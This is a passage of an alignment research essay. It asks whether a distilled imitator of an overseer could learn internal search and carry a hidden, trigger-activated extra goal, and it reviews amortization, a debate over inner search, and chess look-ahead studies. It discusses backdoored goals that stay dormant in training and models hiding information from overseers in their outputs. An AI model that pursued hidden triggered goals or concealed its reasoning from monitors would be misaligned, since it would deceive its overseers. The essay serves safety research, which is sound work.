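The number of possible goals exactly cancels the bits needed to refer to one of them, but not the bits needed for the rule that activates it. Some of the rule's bits may cancel for the same reason. If any customer code missing from the training data can serve as the trigger, the bits that specify the code can take almost any value. But the bits that connect the goal to the planner and keep the goal inactive on every training question must be right. If only 100 bits had to take particular values, all the imitators with an extra goal would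 together be about $10^{30}$ times less likely than the plain imitator. By this measure, a goal can take up a negligible share of a trillion parameters and still be extremely unlikely to appear by chance.

The better replies therefore appeal to the goal's origin. The imitator may have inherited it from training on other tasks before it learned from the overseer. A preference for East could have been useful in one of those tasks, for instance in scheduling deliveries for a company whose only depot was in the east. That earlier training would have produced the reference, the connection to the planner and perhaps part of the rule. During imitation, the goal would then only need to not interfere with learning from the overseer.

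The preference could also be left over from a proxy, meaning a rough substitute for what training rewards. Suppose East is next to the ring road, so routes through East are usually fast. Early in training, "go through East" would be a good guess at the overseer's answer, and the model would improve by adopting it. Later the model would learn to estimate finishing times properly, which would make the guess unnecessary. The leftover preference isn't strictly an unexercised goal, because it once changed the model's answers. But after it stops changing them, the imitation loss affects it just as it would an unexercised goal.

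Proxies more often explain why a model has the wrong goal than why it has an extra goal alongside the right one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for red things, in which case finding red things is its goal. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's talk, describes a more hopeful path, in which gradient descent keeps adjusting an early proxy until it is essentially the same as the training objective, so no extra goal is left.

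This path is easier if redirecting the planner takes few parameters. In his comments on Hubinger's talk, Kirk argued that a model's goals and its knowledge probably use the same internal concepts, so a goal that refers to one concept can easily shift to another. If pointing the planner at East takes 50 parameters, pointing it at the overseer's answer instead takes about as few. The preference for East survives as an extra goal only if the imitator gains the better target without losing the old one, and training doesn't remove the old one once no answer depends on it.

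## Why imitation might not need internal search

An extra goal is easy to add if the imitator already has a planner, but an imitator trained on an overseer who plans may not have one. When the overseer compares starting at the riverside with starting at the hospital, the training example records only the order the overseer chose. After enough examples, the imitator might produce good orders without comparing any, because most of the optimizing happened before it received the question.

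### Paying for the optimization in advance

Researchers call this *amortization*, after the accounting term for spreading out a cost. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes it for systems that have to solve many similar problems of the form

$$y^*(c) \in \arg\min_y T(y;c).$$

For the delivery company, $c$ is a list of addresses, $y$ is an order for visiting them and $T$ is the finishing time. An ordinary solver starts from scratch on each list and keeps improving $y$ until $T$ stops falling. An amortized model learns the mapping from lists to best orders once, then produces an order for a new list in a single pass. Amos calls the model *fully amortized* if it never computes $T$ when it runs.

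Amortization can save a great deal of time. In one of Amos's examples, a network compresses each picture of a handwritten digit into a few numbers, and finding the best numbers for a picture is an optimization problem. Solving a batch of 1,024 such problems from scratch takes 8 seconds. The amortized model finds equally good solutions in 0.4 milliseconds, which Amos reports as a 25,000-fold speed-up (the rounded times give 20,000).

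Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts this with *direct* optimization, in which a system computes its answer to each new situation when it arises, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves. According to the post, the main difficulty with amortization is getting a set of solved problems to learn from. An amplified overseer produces such a set, so distillation is a natural case of amortization.

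The model loses flexibility. A chess program with tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas an amortized player has to see millions of games and depends on new positions resembling old ones. Amos similarly finds that full amortization tends to work best when solutions are predictable and the range of problems isn't too large. If the imitator learned its routes in a town with three bridges and two of them close, its learned rules might keep sending vans to the closed bridges, while a planner could work out new routes immediately.

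But training a network on solved problems doesn't determine what happens inside it. Conjecture accepts that for some problems, the best way to get from question to answer may be to solve the problem within the network. For instance, language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their prompt, and they might do it with an internal version of gradient descent. Conjecture tentatively thinks that powerful search within one forward pass is difficult for current architectures, because a pass has a fixed length and can't loop or branch.

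### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect search anyway. Their *compression argument* is that training favours simple models, and search is a simple way to get complicated behaviour. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions to store a move for each, but tree search guided by heuristics plays all three well. The argument doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, or to a classifier trained on random noise, which has no pattern to compress. Delivery planning seems closer to chess, since the addresses change every day but the structure of the problem stays the same.

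Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that this kind of simplicity ignores running time. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers often write short, slow programs to save their own time, but gradient descent has a fixed amount of computation. In Vendrov's illustration, the network it adjusts can take at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million small calculations in each, and can hold only 100 kilobytes of intermediate results, so any search has to fit within those limits.

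For the van, "try every order and keep the fastest" takes a few lines of code, but forty addresses have about $8 \times 10^{47}$ orders. Vendrov's budget is 5 billion operations. If adding up the travel times for one order takes 40 operations, the network could check 125 million orders if it did nothing else. Picking the best of 125 million gives about 27 bits of optimization, while finding the best of all the orders takes about 159. Nobody would plan routes this way, and better search methods need far fewer evaluations, but often because they use knowledge about roads and distances. That knowledge makes the program longer and leaves much of the work to heuristics again.

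Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on program length to favour search and a penalty on running time to disfavour it. They thought heuristics generally made sense for models that use far more computation in training than in operation. The disagreement is about how strongly gradient descent favours short programs.

Vendrov thinks training hardly favours models with short descriptions. In his view, it favours weights with a low norm, meaning a small sum of squares, and these can still need a long description. For example, a million irregular weights of about 0.001 have a sum of squares near 1, which is lower than the 4 from a single weight of 2, but they take far more space to write down.

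Wentworth argued that training still favours policies with short descriptions. If a policy needs only a few parameters, the others can vary freely, so the policy fills a larger region of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that it should then be possible to distil a model like GPT-3 into one 10 to 100 times smaller, but in practice performance fell dramatically when models were shrunk by more than a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, doubted this test because a region is already very large if half of its directions are free, and those directions may not line up with individual parameters that someone could delete. He also had unfinished mathematics suggesting that low norm and short description might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux for him.

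Even if Bushnaq is right, the imitator can use a short search program only if the program can finish within one pass. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Heuristics save little computation there, so a preference for short programs could be enough to favour search. A real town has many regularities, so the delivery problem gives much less reason to expect search than a random maze does.

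### How varied the tasks have to be

Search becomes more useful when the imitator must handle many unrelated kinds of questions. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, each of $N$ kinds of task receives $(P-f(x))/N+x$ bits of optimization, and training selects the $x$ that maximizes this total.

Suppose that training supplies $P = 10{,}000$ bits, that learning a search that adds $x$ bits at run time uses $f(x) = 100x$ of them, and that one pass can fit at most 40 bits of search. With 10 kinds of task, heuristics alone provide 1,000 bits per task. Learning the full search uses 4,000 bits, which leaves 600 bits of tuning per task, or 640 with the 40 added at run time. With 1,000 kinds of task, heuristics alone provide only 10 bits per task, while search provides $6 + 40 = 46$.

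| Kinds of task, $N$ | Heuristics only | Full search | Best mixture if $f(x) = 2.5x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 640 | 1,001, with 2 bits of search |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 110, with 20 bits of search |
| 1,000 | 10 | 46 | 46, with 40 bits of search |

The switch comes at $N = 100$ because each bit of search takes 100 bits to learn, and that loss spread over 100 tasks is one bit per task. $P$ doesn't affect the switch. If twice as many bits were available for training, both options would improve by the same amount.

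The last column makes a different assumption about how hard search is to learn. Full search still takes 4,000 bits to learn, but the first few bits of search are much easier to learn than the later ones. The best amount of search then rises steadily with $N$, with no sudden switch, until it reaches the limit of 40 bits. For 100 kinds of task, a mixture beats both pure strategies.

These numbers all depend on each kind of task needing a completely distinct policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into tasks at several levels. Every list of forty addresses is a new problem, but "visit neighbouring addresses together" helps with nearly all of them. If 1,000 kinds of question fall into 50 families, and one policy works for a whole family, $N$ is effectively 50. Heuristics then give 200 bits and search gives 160, so heuristics do better.

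Search may also need adjustment for each kind of task. A roster planner, for example, has to predict the effects of moving a driver to another shift, which a route planner does not. If this adjustment takes $a$ bits per kind of task, full search gains $40 - 4{,}000/N - a$ bits over heuristics. If $a$ exceeds 40, search is not worthwhile however varied the tasks are.

Experiments on small transformers have found a switch that resembles the one in the model. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained networks on a limited number of tasks in three settings. In one, each task was an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network had to predict further draws from earlier ones. When there were few urns, the network behaved as if it was working out which familiar urn the draws came from. When there were many, it relied on the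 colour frequencies in the draws it had seen, which also works for a new urn. For linear regression, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) puts the change somewhat below $2^{15}$, or 32,768, training tasks.

But longer training had an effect that the toy model doesn't predict. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks of Wurgaft and colleagues first learned the general method, then returned to relying on the familiar tasks. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. The networks learn the general method first because it is simpler, but eventually switch to the memorized solution because it predicts the training tasks better. This suggests that a heavily trained imitator could rely on specialized solutions even if its questions are quite varied.

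The general methods in these experiments were direct calculations, not search. One was counting colours, and the other was ridge regression, the standard formula that the regression networks matched. The experiments support the idea that variety favours general methods, but they don't show whether a general method for planning would have to compare alternatives or accept new goals.

### Heuristics that serve many goals

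Wentworth replied to Vendrov that search can be both efficient and general. One way is *relaxation*, where the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the exit, then explore first in directions that shorten this distance. A route planner could find a short tour while ignoring promised delivery times, then adjust the tour to meet those times.

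Relaxation works for many kinds of problem, and the heuristics it produces tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. If a bridge jams at 8 a.m. every day, crossing it earlier helps both a van that needs to finish sooner and one that is supposed to pass the East depot. Wentworth's explanation is that an environment imposes many of the same constraints on very different goals, so a heuristic that deals with a tight constraint is useful for many of them.

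On this view, heuristics compete with search for computation, but they also reduce the computation that search needs. A network that has learned them for its ordinary work already has part of an efficient planner. They could also reduce the computation needed for an extra goal, except where they are habits tied to the overseer's usual goals.

Wentworth also pointed out that search is recursive. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. Reusing one procedure that accepts any destination takes much less machinery than having a separate procedure for every part of the trip. Compactness therefore also favours a planner with a goal input.

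Vendrov called the point about general ways of producing heuristics "a strong argument". Wentworth's post had moved him substantially towards expecting inner algorithms like A*, despite the extra computation they need, and he added the post to the caveats in his own. But he thought the recursive structure mattered only for recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly. In a transformer, a procedure that calls itself three levels deep within one pass needs a separate copy in the layers for each level, so it loses much of its compactness. Vendrov also continued to reject the compression argument, on which Wentworth's case partly depends.

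The objection about transformers is weaker when a model reasons in writing, as leading language models now routinely do, because every word it writes becomes an input to the next pass. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes search as a process in which the next step and when to stop both depend on the results so far. A single pass struggles with this because it can't take more steps on a harder problem. In an idealized analysis, a transformer can carry out any computation of a given length if it writes out enough intermediate steps.

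An imitator that reasoned in writing could therefore search recursively, although the overseer might be able to read much of the search. The original form of distillation trains the model to answer directly. Even then, the model needs many forward passes to write out an order for forty addresses, and Conjecture notes that a model could in principle hide information in its output for later passes to use.

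### What repeated distillation changes

Each round of amplification and distillation can change how many kinds of task the imitator faces and how much planning its answers require. The questions get harder, and the imitator has to answer sub-questions as well as the original ones, so $N$ will probably grow. But different questions often split into the same sub-questions. Planning routes, rosters and repair jobs may all require estimating how long something will take. An imitator that learns to do this once and reuses the skill has fewer unrelated policies to learn than if it learned to answer each question separately. It still has to answer the original question in one go, so it benefits only if its weights reuse what it learned.

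The depth of planning grows more predictably. If every question splits into three, then after ten rounds an answer can depend on $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ questions at the bottom of the tree. The imitator's passes don't get longer with each round, so it can't work through the whole tree in one pass. It needs heuristics that skip most of the tree or a much more compact search.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many planning steps networks can learn to do in a single pass. It used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length leading out from the centre. The network received the graph and the far end of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch. Since the branches look the same from the centre, it had to trace the connection internally. The researchers trained each network on branches of a single length, using only the correct final answer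 as feedback.

A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to plan up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Language models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve problems with up to eight. The models could carry out the longer computation but couldn't discover it from final answers alone. Models trained to write out the steps solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

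Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They suggested that gradient descent might not find a useful search algorithm if much of it had to be in place before performance improved. On the star graphs, a network that traces five of six steps may do no better than one that traces none, so training provides little signal for improving a partial search.

Repeated distillation might avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps in one pass because their training included shallow problems alongside deep ones. Amplification has a similar progression, since the imitator learns short plans in early rounds and the overseer then extends them. It could therefore produce deeper internal planning than training a new model directly on the final overseer's answers, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this kind of distillation.

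The number of layers may not tightly limit how far ahead a transformer can look. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with $k$ layers that looks ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, or 33 steps for eight layers and 129 for ten. Gradient-based training can find this solution if the training data contain suitable worked examples. But distillation as Christiano and colleagues described it omits the working from its training examples.

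Tracing a path is also much easier than planning a van's day. The successful small networks in the study by Xu and colleagues seemed to work backwards from the target. A star graph has only one path from the target back to the centre, so the networks took a destination as input but didn't have to compare routes. A van with forty stops has a huge number of possible routes, so an imitator may run out of capacity for explicit planning at much shallower depths than networks reach on star graphs.

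### What an extra goal would have to pay for

If the imitator has no search, an extra goal that can adapt to new situations needs its own planner, which is the term $p$ in the formula. In the toy model with 10 kinds of task, using only heuristics leaves 1,000 bits for each task. Adding a 40-bit search that serves only the East depot would leave 600 bits for each task, so the overseer would get worse answers and the planner would not help with imitation. With 1,000 kinds of task, training would have built the search anyway, and the goal could share it.

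Amortization can't easily replace a planner for pursuing an extra goal. To learn good heuristics for favouring East, a network needs examples of routes that favour East, and the overseer doesn't provide them. Training also can't improve these heuristics while the goal is inactive, because they never affect an answer. An imitator with a planner could work out how to favour East the first time the goal became active, while one with only heuristics would need rules that happened to be left over from something else it had learned.

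Many networks may fall somewhere in between. One commenter on Vendrov's post expected them to learn a great many heuristics and a much more efficient search that uses them. Amos describes *semi-amortized* models, which typically start from a learned guess and improve it over several steps using the objective. An imitator might similarly start from a learned guess at the order of stops, then try swapping neighbouring stops and keep the swaps that save time.

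If that last stage could take a preference for East as its objective, it might send the van past the depot whenever this required only a small change. It couldn't reorganize the whole day around East, because its starting guesses would still come from what it had learned about finishing early. Some semi-amortized models search only within a learned space of good solutions. If the imitator learned that space from the overseer's answers, it might not contain the best routes for East.

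An extra goal could require many more parameters even if the imitator already had a nearly complete planner. Suppose it has 99% of the invented billion-parameter planner that East would need. The missing 1% is 10 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as the 10,050 for the reference and the rule. A planner specialized in routes could serve a preference about routes with few parameters beyond those 10,050, but a goal that also involved rosters would require adding the machinery to plan them.

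A single triggered behaviour, such as "If the order contains this customer code, visit East first", needs no planner, only a way to detect the code and a fixed response to it. Researchers have deliberately trained triggered behaviours into language models, and an imitator made entirely of heuristics could contain one too. But a fixed response can't adapt. If the road to the depot is closed, the van will still head for it unless another rule covers that case. At 10,000 parameters per rule, 100,000 rules would use as many parameters as the billion-parameter planner. A preference for East that had to work in only a few hundred situations would therefore take far fewer parameters to store as a list of rules than as a goal with its own planner.

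## Experiments on networks trained to copy the results of search

Game-playing programs are the closest available test of what an imitator learns from a planner. In AlphaZero and similar programs, the tree search corresponds to the amplified overseer, and the network that learns to predict its choices is trained only on the search's results. The improved network then guides the next round of search, much as an improved imitator assists the person in the next round of amplification. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the tree search a "policy improvement operator" because it turns the network's move probabilities into stronger ones for the network to match.

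Researchers know exactly what the search computes, and they can measure how well the network plays without it. But the search always has the same goal, to win, so these experiments can show whether imitation produces look-ahead, but not whether it produces a planner that accepts other goals.

### How much of the search's strength a network keeps

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After 40 days of training, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program with tree search had 5,185 (*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, 2026). An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so the gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program.

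The rating of 3,055 seems to be below those of the best human players, although *Clarifying mesa-optimization* put it above them. The 2026 paper gives 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals, and Google DeepMind (2017) plotted a rating of about 3,500 for the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The comparison with humans is rough because the ratings come from different pools of games. KataGo, a later Go program, shows a similar pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates its rating at about 2,738 without search, which is the level of a weak professional, and at about 4,500 with 512 search steps per move.

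These gaps measure how much an outside search adds to a network rather than how much the network computes internally. If a network learned to look further ahead in a single pass, the tree search that uses it would probably improve too, so the gap might not shrink.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, instead used a fixed teacher, the chess engine Stockfish 16. They collected positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For each legal move in a position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. Producing the resulting 15.3 billion examples would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To choose a move during play, the researchers ran the transformer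 on every legal move and picked the one with the highest prediction.

The transformer reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't simply have memorized the answers. The researchers also held a tournament between their transformer and several other systems, with ratings on a separate scale:

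| Network | Rating alone | Rating with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero's policy network | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2,299 | 2,711 (its teacher, Stockfish) | 412 |

A difference of 412 points means the transformer would score about 9% against its teacher. Stockfish also solved 99.8% of the puzzles. A chess master who looked at the transformer's games found occasional tactical mistakes, and the transformer sometimes failed to finish off a winning position. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three moves looked no better than a mate in five. The transformer could therefore switch between winning plans without completing any. For online play, the researchers added a rule that let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them seemed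 almost certain to win, so a small amount of explicit search contributed to the rating of 2,895.

The transformer also received more information than the delivery imitator would, because it learned a score for every legal move. Learning only Stockfish's chosen move is closer to distillation, and in a smaller experiment with 9-million-parameter models, it reduced puzzle accuracy from 83.3% to 65.7%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the amount of data, since each position provides about 29 scored moves but only one best move.

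### A very small student

In some tasks, a very simple network can keep most of the advantage of the expert it copies. In *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024) studied how to find rare items in a large database, such as molecules that bind to a certain protein, with only 100 tests. A greedy method always tests the most likely candidate. The expert method considers both possible test results for each candidate and estimates how many targets the remaining tests would find after each result, which takes a long time on large databases.

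The student was a network with five hidden layers of 8, 16, 32, 16 and 8 units. If it scores one candidate at a time, it has about 1,400 parameters. It learned from small artificial problems, and the researchers repeatedly asked the expert what to do in the situations that the student's own choices led to. They then tested it on real data, counting how many targets each method found:

| Task | Greedy | Student | Look-ahead expert |
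|---|---|---|---|
| Disease hotspots | 48.2 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| Clothing images | 51.7 | 85.7 | 88.2 |
| Metal alloys | 88.8 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Drug discovery | 80.7 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

On the clothing images, the student kept about 93% of the expert's advantage over the greedy method. In a database of 6.7 million molecules, the student took 37 minutes per choice, while the researchers estimated that the expert would take about ten hours.

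A network this small can't simulate what would happen after each test, but the researchers designed its four inputs to provide some of the information that look-ahead would use. Two are the candidate's probability of being a target and the number of tests left. The other two add up the probabilities and the similarities of the candidate's nearest neighbours, using about as many neighbours as there are tests left. These sums indicate how much a region could yield if the search continued there. So a heuristic can reproduce most of the benefit of look-ahead once it has the right summary of the situation. The delivery imitator would have to learn such summaries from the overseer's answers, and many planning questions may have no summary that is simple enough.

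### What "without search" leaves open

Ruoss and colleagues describe their transformer as playing chess without explicit search, meaning that no program outside the network builds a tree of future moves. This doesn't rule out look-ahead inside the network's 16 layers. The description also omits a simple step outside the network. Both the chess transformer and Nguyen and colleagues' student score every available option, and then separate code picks the best one.

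A network that recognises useful patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, could therefore get the same rating as one that calculates a few moves ahead, or one that uses patterns to choose which moves to examine.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, partly because a transformer might carry out one step of a search in each layer. Puzzle accuracy was 40.5% with four layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. Extra layers would help both a network that looks ahead step by step and one that builds complex patterns out of simpler ones. The two-layer network solved 54.7% of the puzzles, more than the four-layer one, which fits neither explanation well.

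### Look-ahead inside Leela's policy network

More direct evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine similar to AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of its policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela's developers had trained this version by supervised learning on the tree searches of an earlier model, which is very close to distillation. The network keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it stores about one square at a time.

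The researchers selected positions in which look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any where a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's correct moves. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

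Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is what the player does after the opponent's reply. They tested whether Leela uses information about this move when choosing the first one:

- They made a small change to the board, such as shifting one piece, so that the correct first move was no longer good. They then copied Leela's internal representation of a single square from the changed board into its run on the original board. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the ordinary squares averaged 0.55.
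- One attention head in a late layer often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. The network has about 1.5 million such connections.
- Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. If the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing on information about its landing square. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this type of intervention reduced the log odds by at least 1.5.

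They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state, to predict where the third move would land. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of Leela. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the interventions are stronger evidence that the look-ahead affects Leela's choice of move.

The result applies mainly to positions with a forced sequence of moves. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, typically because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. That share was 47% before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines.

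*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, though the strength of the effect varied greatly. Probes could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and Cruz suggests this is near the network's limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela switch to the other. This is some evidence that the network compares candidates, which the earlier study had left open.

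Cruz's results also suggest that the look-ahead is quite specialized. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found was most important when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed, and much less important in other types of puzzle. Some heads behaved differently when checkmate was near. A planner made of many special cases would be harder to reuse for another goal than a single procedure that handles every position the same way.

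### When the network looks ahead but plays something else

Leela may compute the right sequence and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the network's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer would favour. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Using almost the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, the paper found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

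The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles, and blocking the same attention connection again made the correct move less likely. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that Leela's late layers biased it towards safe play. When they changed the activity of one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

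Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the tree search that generates Leela's training data. The search gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the training target doesn't explain Leela's mistakes. Positions like these probably never appeared in training. Leela seems to favor safe moves in them because doing so is usually sensible in ordinary games, but here it leads to the wrong move.

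Leela both searches and uses heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the search. Finding look-ahead in the delivery imitator would therefore not show that its answers come from looking ahead. The experiment also changed Leela's moves by adjusting its preferences in one layer, without retraining. But those preferences were still about how to win at chess, so the result is little evidence on whether the same look-ahead could serve an unrelated goal.

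### When training favours a search algorithm

The chess studies show what particular networks learned, but researchers can't easily change which patterns appear in millions of games. They can control the training data much more precisely with graphs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way links between points, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. No search program produced the answers, but as in distillation, the training examples contained only the answer, not the steps for finding it.

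Randomly generated graphs usually required the network to look only one or two steps ahead, and a six-layer transformer trained on them did poorly on longer paths. The researchers then built a "balanced" training set in which every search depth was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. The same architecture trained on this set was nearly perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested. So whether the network learned to search depended on whether shortcuts could handle its training data.

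Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful networks search. For every point in the graph, the network keeps a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so a set can double in size from one layer to the next. For example, if B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B, the network can add C to the set for A. The network takes the goal as an input, but it never generates complete routes and compares them.

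This ability didn't scale well. With eight layers, networks became very unlikely to learn the task as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't learn it more reliably, even on graphs with at most 31 points. Letting networks write out the steps of a search made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs. Xu and colleagues had much more success with written steps, but they used simpler, star-shaped graphs and started from large language models, while Saparov and colleagues trained very small networks from scratch. Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger models, or training that moves gradually from easy to hard problems, might do better.

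Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for some of these failures in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected when the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its points, is at most $3^L$ steps (9 for two layers, 27 for three). Training examples within this limit push the network towards the exact algorithm, while larger ones push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has. When the researchers removed the examples beyond the limit, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

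If this holds for more complex planning, the imitator might be more likely to learn search in early rounds of amplification, because the answers depend on only a few steps. In later rounds it would tend to learn heuristics instead if most answers required more steps than it can carry out. Adding harder planning questions would then make internal search less likely, unless the imitator could write out its steps or had already learned a search that training preserved.

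### Results that would distinguish the explanations

Researchers could test how much of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead by blocking the connections that carry it and having the network play ordinary games. If its rating fell much more than when similar connections were blocked at random, that would suggest that look-ahead matters well beyond the selected puzzles. If the rating hardly changed, heuristics would probably account for most of its ordinary play.

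Sandmann and colleagues measured Leela's rating layer by layer. Its moves would earn a rating of only 1,117 if read off after layer 11, but 2,268 at the final output. Most of the improvement therefore comes in the layers where Jenner and colleagues saw information about the third move reach the first. This timing hints that look-ahead causes the improvement but doesn't prove it on its own, because those layers also contain the preference for safe play, and the output stage may not fully reveal what earlier layers have computed.

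Unfamiliar positions are another possible test, since heuristics should do worse when the usual patterns no longer apply. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter chess transformer and gave it positions very different from its training data. It still consistently chose legal moves, and it found good moves in unusual puzzles. This rules out simple memorization of familiar boards, but not the use of general rules about how pieces interact, which could also work on unfamiliar boards. A better test would use pairs of positions that look equally familiar but take different numbers of moves to solve. A network that relied on look-ahead should fail when the solution is longer than it can look ahead, while one that relied on patterns should do about equally well on both.

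To test whether a network compares alternatives, researchers would have to change its internal estimate of one of them. In the delivery imitator, they could look for an estimate of how long the day would take with a riverside start, then gradually increase it. If the imitator compares plans, it should switch to the hospital start at about the point where this estimate exceeds the one for the hospital start. If it has only learned which start usually goes with which addresses, researchers may not find such an estimate, or changing it may not change the route.

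## Whether a learned planner can serve a second goal

Leela's policy network looks ahead, but only to win at chess. An extra goal is easy to add only if the imitator's planner can work towards other goals. The argument's second premise implies that it can, because the overseer pursues different sub-goals on different questions and the imitator's search therefore takes a goal as an input. Researchers have tried to redirect trained networks in a box-pushing game, in mazes and in rhyming poems, and anyone who writes a prompt for a language model gives it a new goal.

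### What would show that a planner is reusable

A direct test is to find where the network represents its goal, replace only that representation, and check whether the network plans competently for the new goal. In the delivery imitator, researchers would look for whatever encodes "finish as early as possible" and replace it with "pass the East depot". If the planner is reusable, the imitator should then produce a route through all forty addresses that passes the East depot, avoids the closed roads and keeps neighbouring addresses together.

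Many interventions change the imitator's next step or its plan without changing its goal. If researchers push the van towards East at the first junction and the rest of the day stays the same, they have changed only the next step. If they write a route through East into the imitator's internal state and the van follows it, they have changed the plan, but they did part of the planning themselves. They have changed the goal only if the imitator works out the new route itself.

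The test should also include goals that training never covered. Suppose the overseer sometimes asked for the fastest route and sometimes for the cheapest. The imitator might have learned separate habits for each, so that changing the goal only changes which habits it uses. That explanation is much harder to defend if the imitator also plans well for a goal it was never trained on.

Since an edit may work only partly, it helps to have a score. Let $S$ be the share of routes that pass East without adding more than ten minutes to the day. Researchers can measure it for ordinary answers, for answers after the edit, and for answers to questions that openly ask for routes through East:

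$$R = \frac{S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{ordinary}}}{S_{\text{asked}} - S_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

Hypothetical shares of 65%, 20% and 80% give an $R$ of 45/60, or 0.75. A low $R$ could mean that the planner is tied to its usual goal, or that the researchers found only part of the goal representation.

### Changing the plan in Sokoban

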